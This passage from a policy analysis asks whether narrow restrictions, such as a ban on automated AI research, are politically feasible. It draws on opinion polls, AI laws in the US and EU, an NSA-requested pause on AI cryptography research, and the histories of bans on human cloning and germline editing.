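Support for a ban also depends on the alternative on the ballot. Voters could generally either restrict data centres or leave the existing rules in place, and the June survey suggests that this choice favours a ban most. In that survey, 57% would keep data centres out when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but only 38% would when the alternative included such rules. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes this as majority support for the regulated option, but 47% chose it, and Democrats divided evenly, 44% to 44%.

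The rules in that question covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers. None would have lowered electricity bills, so it is surprising that they reduced opposition by 19 points. A rule that made companies pay for the extra power and water might have reduced it further. Some respondents may have cared about AI safety, and others may have taken any mention of rules as a sign that somebody responsible would be in charge.

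Politicians responded much faster to local anger over data centres than to general worries about AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that midterm candidates from both parties were embracing data-centre pauses, while likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided backing Sanders. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Visible effects on local residents seem to have helped these restrictions more than narrowness could have. A ban on automated AI research would lack that advantage, because the research doesn't visibly affect people's neighbourhoods or bills.

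### Why majority support seldom decides legislation

Many people who fear AI do not base their vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine, around the start of June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A senator who ignores these voters' fears about AI may lose very few of their votes if they care more about prices or healthcare.

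Concern grew over the summer. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling the issue, so voters still had no obvious party to reward. Later that month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Opinion like this gives candidates a reason to express concern, but no guidance on which bill to support.

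Popular policies are often not adopted. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. They concluded that wealthy people and business groups had much more independent influence than average citizens. Critics such as Peter Enns replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way regardless. The two groups may differ somewhat on AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

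Support can also shrink when a general idea becomes a specific proposal. In 2013, polls found that around 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Three years later, Maine held a referendum on background checks, and voters rejected the measure by 52% to 48% after a campaign over its details. Senate rules and lobbyists' access to politicians can't explain that result, because voters decided it directly. No proposal to ban an AI research practice has yet been through a campaign like that, so even 76% agreement in a short online survey doesn't guarantee that support would hold through one.

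A narrow rule on a technical subject is especially vulnerable to industry influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win disputes over technical subjects that few voters follow, because politicians rely on the companies' expertise. They lose much of this advantage once the public starts paying attention. The number of days a model must wait before it can assist research is such a subject, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice if a committee reduced a 90-day wait to 14.

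## Which AI restrictions have been enacted and kept

Governments have mostly kept their bans on specific uses of AI, but have delayed, weakened or replaced several broader sets of duties. This partly supports the view that narrow rules last longer. However, most of the banned uses, such as posting fake nude images or scoring citizens on their behaviour, were never important to the leading AI companies. Hardly any of the bans limit how a company develops a model.

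### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, classmates of two high school students used "nudify" software to turn ordinary social media photos of them into fake explicit images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes how this incident led to a Senate hearing and a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed a first version in December 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed the next version unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Kennedy's later kill-switch bill, by contrast, met an objection in the Senate.

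The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law covers both real images and "digital forgeries", or deepfakes. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

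The criminal ban took effect immediately. Websites and apps that host users' content had another year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

The Act doesn't ban making fake images privately, selling software that makes them or training models that can, so it restricts AI developers very little unless they also run a social network. Companies that do run one had little reason to defend this material, and Meta, Google and TikTok all supported the bill. The vote shows that a narrow ban can pass easily when the harm is obvious and no powerful group wants to cause it, as we would expect if the selection objection is right.

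Miers accepts that the harm is serious but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" because she thinks its removal process will in practice reach far more speech than the crime does. The incentives support her concern, since a platform risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful image online but the Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. Congress voted on the narrow crime and the broad removal system together, so the near-unanimous vote does not show how much support the removal system would have had alone.

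### The European Union's bans and its wider duties

The EU AI Act allows a more direct comparison because it contains both narrow bans and broad duties. Article 5 originally banned eight practices. It forbids AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions or exploits their age, disability or poverty. It also bans harmful social scoring, predicting crime from personality profiles alone, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion. The eighth ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

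The Act's largest set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to judge borrowers. Companies may still sell these systems, but they must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and check that each system meets the requirements before selling it.

The bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted the final text the following June.

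| Part of the AI Act | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | Started on time and remain in force |
| Duty to ensure staff understand AI | February 2025 | Started on time, weakened in July 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Started on time |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
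| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. European lawmakers extended the list of bans while giving companies more time to meet the wider duties.

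The EU has weakened its duty to train staff in AI but has not similarly weakened its bans. The duty took effect on the same day as the original bans but applied to every organisation that provided or used AI at work. After complaints about the burden, especially on small firms, the EU changed the rule so that employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

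Besides breadth, there are practical explanations for the postponement of the high-risk duties. The regulation attributes it to late technical standards and to national governments' failure to set up the necessary authorities on time. A company doesn't need a technical standard to stop selling a social scoring system, but without one it can't easily prove that a hiring system is accurate enough. The duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, were also broad, yet they started on time after the Commission published a code of practice to guide companies. A narrow ban on automated AI development could also be delayed if officials first had to agree on how to measure automation.

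The rest of the package also helped the new bans pass. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that negotiators failed twice before reaching a deal. Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started that August, so businesses and many governments badly wanted the law to pass. The public was also angry because xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children the previous winter. Supporters of a narrow rule may do best by attaching it to a bill that its likely opponents need.

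### Colorado's law

Colorado's experience was similar to Europe's, but its law fared worse. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, including those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. It would have required developers and organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations would also have had to assess each system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them.

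Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before its planned start in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before it had taken effect, they replaced it with a lighter law that starts in January 2027. The new law still requires companies to notify people and explain unfavourable decisions, but it drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments.

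Colorado's law probably failed partly because it would have affected so many organisations. It would have covered employers, banks, hospitals and landlords as well as software companies, which gave many kinds of businesses a reason to object. A narrow rule for five frontier developers would create fewer opponents. So would a halt to frontier training, at least at first, because it would directly bind the same few companies. Colorado's failure therefore suggests that duties spread across the whole economy are politically difficult, but it is only indirect evidence about a broad pause.

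### When police wanted the banned technology

Narrow bans have been less likely to survive intact when a powerful group wanted to do what they forbade. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted their police to keep it, and the final AI Act lets police use it to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. Police generally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act also exempts national security altogether.

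Some American bans on facial recognition did not last. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically approved it, and a year later the legislature gave general approval, with conditions. New Orleans banned its police from using it in December 2020, but in July 2022, after violent crime had risen, the city allowed them to use it to investigate violent crimes. Both bans were very narrow, covering one technology and one kind of user, but this did not protect them once police and their supporters could argue that people were dying because of the bans.

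AI companies have at least as strong a reason to want automated research as police had to want facial recognition, and they could make a similar argument if a competitor or a foreign country seemed to be moving ahead. The facial recognition bans are small cases, but somebody with influence wanted them to end. That makes them a better guide than the TAKE IT DOWN Act to how companies would treat a ban on automated AI development.

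### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, none of which has a company at the frontier of AI. It reviews laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by the end of July 2026, but excludes defence and national security.

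They found 127 provisions that prohibit something and sorted them by target. Ninety are use prohibitions, which forbid a particular application of a system. Another 24 are capability prohibitions, which forbid a system from being able to do something, however people use it. The remaining 13 are outcome prohibitions, which forbid a harmful result, whatever anyone intended.

About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (about five). The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills, so the total of 127 overstates how much these governments have forbidden. The total also reflects how a few of them write their laws, since the EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use prohibitions.

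Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to existing laws. Legislators can add deepfakes to a criminal code or an online safety law without building a new system of regulation, but they have no such starting point for rules on what a model is able to do. So the most severe dangers get the least attention. Only one provision addresses AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

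The provisions closest to a ban on automated AI development concern loss of human control, which Schwab and colleagues define to include systems that recursively self-improve. These provisions vary widely. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for kill switches, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's voluntary code sets out when developers should not proceed. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a specified level of capability, so a legislator who wanted to limit self-improvement would find little existing wording to copy.

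Enforcement is also weak. 56% of the prohibitions do not say how violations would be detected. The share is higher among absolute bans (27 of 39), because many are in criminal codes or ethics charters that rely on complaints. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Legislators who adopted a categorical ban on AI building its successor would probably have to create a way to check compliance.

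### Restricting how AI is made

A ban on automated AI development could technically count as a use prohibition, because it would forbid people to use a model for a particular job. But its users would work for the company that made the model, and they would be producing another model. Most existing use bans cover things that reach the public. A woman may discover a fake image of herself, or a worker may notice that her employer has installed software to read her emotions. If a company lets a model design and run its experiments overnight, nobody outside sees it, and there may be no identifiable victim to complain. An inspector would need access to the company's internal records to know that it had happened.

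Legislators have usually avoided restricting AI research and development. The EU AI Act exempts most research, testing and development that takes place before a product goes on the market. The 2026 regulation restricts the sale and use of systems for generating intimate images, a product almost everyone condemns, but not the underlying research. It states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of image and video systems. A company may sell a general image generator as long as it has reasonable safeguards against the forbidden uses.

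A few laws do regulate AI development. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the American state disclosure laws cover models used only inside a company. But none of these laws prohibits a research method. The Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material comes closer, but it depends on what the developer intends the product to do. The developer of an ordinary model may still use as much automation as it likes.

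Existing laws mostly leave open whether narrow AI bans are more politically feasible than broad ones. No government has enacted a general pause on advanced AI, so we can compare narrow bans only with broad duties, and cannot tell whether a broad ban would have lasted. No legislature has forbidden a frontier developer to do research that it badly wanted to do. Europe's oldest AI bans have been in force for less than two years, too short a time to tell whether they will survive a serious attempt to weaken them.

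### The pause on AI cryptography research

The closest test of a limit on research was a government request rather than a law. In 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, asked AI companies to pause work on breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

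The public learned of the request in early December, but it had been made earlier. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters all three companies had paused. One said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's research had largely stopped in November. VandeHei, however, writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

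The companies' own account is inconclusive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, however, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work should proceed.

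If the Reuters sources are right, the largest American developers stopped research that was producing important results, and no legislature had to vote. This is better evidence that narrow limits are feasible than the ban on deepfake nudes is, because the companies gave up something they were already doing. It also shows that they will sometimes accept restrictions on research as well as on products.

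But code-breaking is a small part of an AI company's business, whereas companies increasingly depend on automated AI research to build their next models. The NSA also had unusual influence. It has long experience with secret cryptographic work, and VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. An agency without this expertise and access would probably find it harder to persuade companies to pause their most valuable research.

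The pause was already causing frustration. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and noted that some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind American ones. Amodei's speed limit would impose a similar delay on each significantly better model, so companies could raise the same complaint every time they finished one. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, predicted that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research instead.

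The restriction may also broaden. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial customers can do, and demand to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Clearances would be a particular problem for companies with many foreign researchers, who could lose access to their own work.

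In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Companies and researchers fought the rules, similar products appeared abroad, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Because the rules were public, people could challenge them and see when they ended. If a company only paused research informally, it could resume and the public might never find out.

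## Human cloning and germline editing

Most AI laws are too new to show how long a narrow ban can last, but governments have been restricting reproductive biology for decades. Cloning is a useful comparison because politicians had to choose between a narrow and a broad ban on the same technology. Almost all of them opposed the birth of cloned babies, yet neither the United Nations nor the US Congress prohibited it. By contrast, Congress passed a restriction on editing the genes of embryos in 2015 with little debate, and it is still in force.

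### What a cloning ban would cover

In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly. They took the nucleus out of a sheep's egg, replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell, and placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. It took 277 attempts to produce one lamb.

The same technique could be used to create cloned human embryos for two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a woman's uterus, and she would give birth to a genetic copy of an existing person. In research cloning, scientists would destroy the embryo after a few days and extract its stem cells, which they hoped to grow into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. A narrow ban would allow scientists to create cloned embryos but forbid implanting them, whereas a broad ban would forbid creating them at all.

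### The deadlock at the United Nations

France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they left out research cloning, which both already prohibited at home, because they did not think a total ban could win enough support. They expected the treaty to set a precedent for harder questions later. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* reports that they called their position "consensus minus one", meaning that only the United States disagreed. C-Fam, which campaigned for a total ban, regarded the proposal as an attempt to win the world's approval for cloning experiments.

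Many governments shared C-Fam's view. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too, enough to prevent the consensus that UN negotiators usually seek. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists the sponsors of the two drafts that competed in 2003. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries proposed a ban on all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others proposed a ban on reproductive cloning that would let each country prohibit, suspend or regulate research cloning. The original French and German plan had left research cloning for later. The Belgian draft treated it as something a country might permit, which made that draft harder for opponents to accept.

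In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the issue for two years. The United Nations reported that the Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. A month later the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year. CBS News reported that Costa Rica had pressed for a vote on its total ban but accepted the delay when it realised it would lose.

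Delegates gave up on a treaty in November 2004 and began writing a non-binding declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted in favour. The declaration asked governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government could therefore keep allowing research cloning by arguing that it was compatible with human dignity.

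Several governments said they would. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records Britain's statement that its research would continue. Canada and Norway voted against the text in committee even though both already banned the two forms of cloning at home. Singapore's representative complained that opponents of medical research had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared. Langlois's *The global governance of human cloning* reports that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, began looking into a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone in 2008. No treaty followed.

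A smaller group of countries had already succeeded in 1998, when the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. It let each country decide what "human being" meant, so countries that disagreed about embryos could sign the same text. The UN declaration was also vague, but by 2005 the two sides had argued over this point for years and neither trusted the other's interpretation.

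### Why Congress never banned cloned babies

The same dispute had begun in Washington. Dave Weldon, a doctor and Republican congressman from Florida, sponsored a House bill to ban all human cloning, including for research. His opponents proposed narrower bans on reproductive cloning only.

| House vote | What the bill would have banned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | All human cloning | Passed, 265 to 162 |
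| February 2003 | Reproductive cloning only, for ten years | Rejected, 174 to 231 |
| February 2003 | All human cloning | Passed, 241 to 155 |
| June 2007 | Reproductive cloning only | Rejected, 204 to 213 |

The broad ban therefore did better in the House than the narrow one, contrary to what supporters of narrow restrictions would predict. Many members believed a human embryo was a human life. For them, research cloning was at least as bad as reproductive cloning, because scientists would create embryos to destroy them.

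The Senate was more closely divided. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, introduced a companion to Weldon's bill. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that President Bush endorsed it and 40 Nobel laureates opposed it. A bipartisan group of four senators, including Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy, offered a bill that banned only reproductive cloning. Either bill would have needed 60 votes.

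The Senate never voted on either bill, partly because the two sides could not agree on which to vote on first. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* describes the negotiations in June 2002. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, supported research cloning and wanted the vote on Brownback's total ban to come first. Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill failed, its supporters would back the narrower one to pass some kind of restriction. If he was right, enough senators might have preferred a narrow ban to nothing, but Brownback, the leading opponent of cloning, had a reason to keep them from choosing it. He suggested a two-year moratorium on all cloning instead, according to Progress Educational Trust's *More hold ups in US cloning debate*, but this did not pass either.

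Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, tried again in 2007 with a bill that did not address research. The bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007), defined cloning as placing a cloned embryo in a uterus and set a penalty of up to ten years in prison. DeGette told the House that it banned reproductive cloning, "nothing more, nothing less." Joseph Pitts, a Pennsylvania Republican, replied that scientists could still create as many cloned embryos as they liked, and that the law would then require them all to die. Weldon told UPI that in this case a partial ban was worse than none.

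Democrats supported DeGette's bill by 190 to 31 and Republicans opposed it by 182 to 14, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*. The bill came up under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, but it won less than half the votes. The procedure may have reduced support for the bill, since DeGette had introduced the bill only the night before. Opponents also suspected that Democrats wanted an easy vote against cloning before the next day's vote on funding for stem cell research.

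Opponents of the narrow bills also had a practical objection. A cloned embryo looks just like one from ordinary fertility treatment, so once laboratories were producing cloned embryos, officials would struggle to stop a doctor from implanting one. Some supporters of a halt to AI training reason similarly when they say governments should act before dangerous models exist.

Congress's failure to pass a law also had few immediate consequences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2001 that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that it had this power, but the biotechnology industry was content with FDA oversight and thought a new law unnecessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any proof. Nobody has since shown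 that they have cloned a person, so Congress has felt little pressure to return to the subject.

State legislatures were more successful than Congress. By April 2006, 13 states had banned reproductive cloning, and six of these had also banned research cloning. California and New Jersey banned reproductive cloning but explicitly allowed research cloning, the compromise that Congress could not reach. Both narrow and broad bans could pass where one side had a secure majority.

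Supporters of a narrow AI rule therefore can't assume that everyone who wants a broader one will vote for theirs. Campaigners against superintelligence might come to see a speed limit on self-improvement as official permission for everything else. There is little evidence of this so far, and the Sanders-Casar bill treats self-modification as a warning sign. The moral disagreement is also less severe. Many opponents of DeGette's bill believed it would require people to kill human beings, and few critics of a 90-day wait would make a comparable objection.

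### Scientists draw a line at pregnancy

Germline editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the resulting children inherit the change and can pass it on. Editing a patient's blood cells does not have this effect, and British and American regulators approved such a treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made both types of editing much easier after 2012.

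In a March 2015 *Nature* article, *Don't edit the human germ line*, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. Lanphier ran Sangamo, a company developing treatments based on editing patients' own cells. He and his co-authors warned that a public outcry over edited babies could damage that work. A few days later, David Baltimore, Jennifer Doudna and other scientists took a narrower position in a *Science* article, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering*. They strongly discouraged attempts to create edited babies but supported laboratory research.

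The organisers of an international summit in Washington, who came from the American, British and Chinese scientific academies, took a similar position that December. They wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies using germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Their statement had no legal force, and they did not specify who would decide whether there was a consensus.

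### A budget clause that works as a ban

That same month, Congress included a rider on germline editing in its year-end spending law. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget. Because the rider was one clause in an enormous bill, no member had to vote on it separately.

In the United States, a researcher who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA and can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless it objects. If the rider had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing applications that involve heritable embryo editing, trials might have gone ahead by default. The version that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) published for the 2026 fiscal year prevents this. It forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an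 embryo to include "a heritable genetic modification". Any such application legally counts as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

The Dickey Amendment, an older rider, has barred the federal health department since 1996 from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Scientists could still use private money, and in 2017 a team in Oregon edited human embryos in the laboratory without federal funding. The germline rider, by contrast, affects private clinics too, because they need the FDA's permission to run a trial.

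Congress could not yet do the same to automated AI development, because AI companies don't need a federal agency's permission to do research. But if a law like Khanna's created a licensing agency, a later Congress could stop licences for a particular practice by adding one clause to the agency's budget.

The germline rider lets scientists modify embryos in a laboratory but not use them to start a pregnancy. DeGette's failed bill offered a similar compromise for cloning. Opponents of embryo research rejected that compromise in 2007 but accepted it for germline editing in 2015. The rider may have been easier to accept because it never mentions laboratory research, so nobody had to vote for a bill that seemed to endorse it. The Dickey Amendment had also already settled whether public money could fund the research.

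Congress has renewed the rider every year since 2015. The most serious challenge came in 2019, when a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee left it out of a draft budget. The full Appropriations Committee restored it within weeks. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House included the rider again in the 2027 spending bill it passed on 4 June 2026. In November, the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026) reported that a stopgap law was funding the government at 2026 levels until 11 December. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider should remain in force at least until then.

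This rule expires every year, but Congress has renewed it for more than a decade. Congress has to pass a budget eventually, and staff usually start from the previous year's text, so the rule tends to carry over. A member who wanted to remove it would have to argue in public for letting companies apply to create genetically modified babies.

### Mitochondrial replacement

The rider has also blocked mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that involves no gene editing. Children inherit their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, from their mothers. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, and faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To avoid this, doctors move the nucleus from the mother's egg, or the nuclear material from a newly fertilised egg, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child gets almost all of its DNA from its parents, but a girl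 would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. The FDA treats this as a heritable modification, so the rider bars it from considering applications to test the technique.

Britain, by contrast, allowed mitochondrial replacement despite its own ban on germline modification. The House of Commons approved the procedure by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, after the country's fertility regulator had spent years reviewing the evidence and consulting the public. The regulator now decides each case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies after the procedure. Australia legalised it in 2022.

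The FDA had also been considering the technique and had asked an expert panel for advice. In February 2016 the panel concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors at first used only male embryos, because men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. By then the rider had been law for nearly two months. John Zhang, a New York doctor, prepared an embryo for a Jordanian couple and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. She gave birth to a boy in 2016. The following year the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

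Britain's ban came with a regulator and a way for Parliament to make exceptions. The American rider has neither, so Congress can permit mitochondrial replacement only by changing the text in a budget negotiation, which it has not done. The rider has been durable, keeping its full scope for a decade, but this has also made it difficult to correct. Similar problems would probably arise in AI, where the technology changes faster. A ban on AI systems modifying other AI systems, for example, might also cover tools that find and repair dangerous behaviour in models.

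### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, to protect children whose fathers had the virus. Doctors already had simpler and safer ways to prevent infection. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019.

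Chinese government guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the group had forged ethical review documents. China then passed a specific law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to seven years in prison. In 2001 France and Germany had wanted every country to forbid roughly what this law covers.

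Neither the 2003 guidelines nor the 2015 summit statement stopped a determined scientist with a small team. But scientists around the world condemned him, and the case led China to replace a weak rule with a much stronger one. It also helps explain why the House committee restored the American rider so quickly in 2019. A visible violation can strengthen a ban that almost everyone still supports. The outcome might have been different if he had cured a fatal disease, or if a rival country had been trying to do it first.

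### Calls for a moratorium and the laws already in force

In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, a *Nature* article by 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, proposed a global moratorium on pregnancies involving heritable edits for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The 18 included Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. After that period, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, explained its reasons and had broad support among its own people. The plan exempted laboratory research and the treatment of patients' own cells.

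Governments did not adopt the plan, and Doudna, another of CRISPR's inventors, did not sign it. In 2020 a commission organised by American and British academies described how a country might one day introduce heritable editing, starting with serious diseases caused by a single gene. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Scientific bodies had become slightly more open to future use but still opposed any immediate use.

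National laws were strict even though the moratorium failed. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries it examined. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, including five that allowed exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. Far fewer had a clear policy on editing embryos in the laboratory, which 23 prohibited and 11 allowed.

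These results suggest that narrow bans are easier to adopt. Three times as many countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos as prohibited the laboratory research that might lead to them. But many of the laws date from before CRISPR, when nobody could have edited an embryo reliably, so legislators were not restricting an existing industry. The survey also counted guidelines as well as statutes, and He Jiankui's experiment showed that guidelines may offer little protection.

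Whether the bans will last is harder to judge, because until recently hardly anyone had much to gain from breaking them. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The biotechnology industry also had more to lose from a scandal than from a ban. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly treat existing patients, so the moratorium would restrict little of their work and might protect their reputation, as Lanphier had argued ten years before. By contrast, the AI companies that would have to give up automated research are the ones that would benefit most from it.

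Embryo editing now has wealthier supporters too. Manhattan Genomics, a New York start-up, announced in 2025 that it would work on correcting disease-causing genes in embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised $30 million that year from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it will first study whether embryo editing can be made safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates.

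These companies can do laboratory research in most of the United States with private money, but the rider prevents them from testing the results in a pregnancy. They could move abroad, as Zhang did, or ask Congress for an exception for serious diseases. They could also try to get the rider left out of one year's budget, but they would still need the FDA to approve a trial.

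## The pause on funding gain-of-function research

The US government's restriction on experiments that might make viruses more dangerous was weaker than the germline rider, which binds private clinics as well as publicly funded scientists. The government only stopped funding the experiments. The pause began in October 2014 and lasted just over three years. Officials have rewritten the rules on this research four times since.

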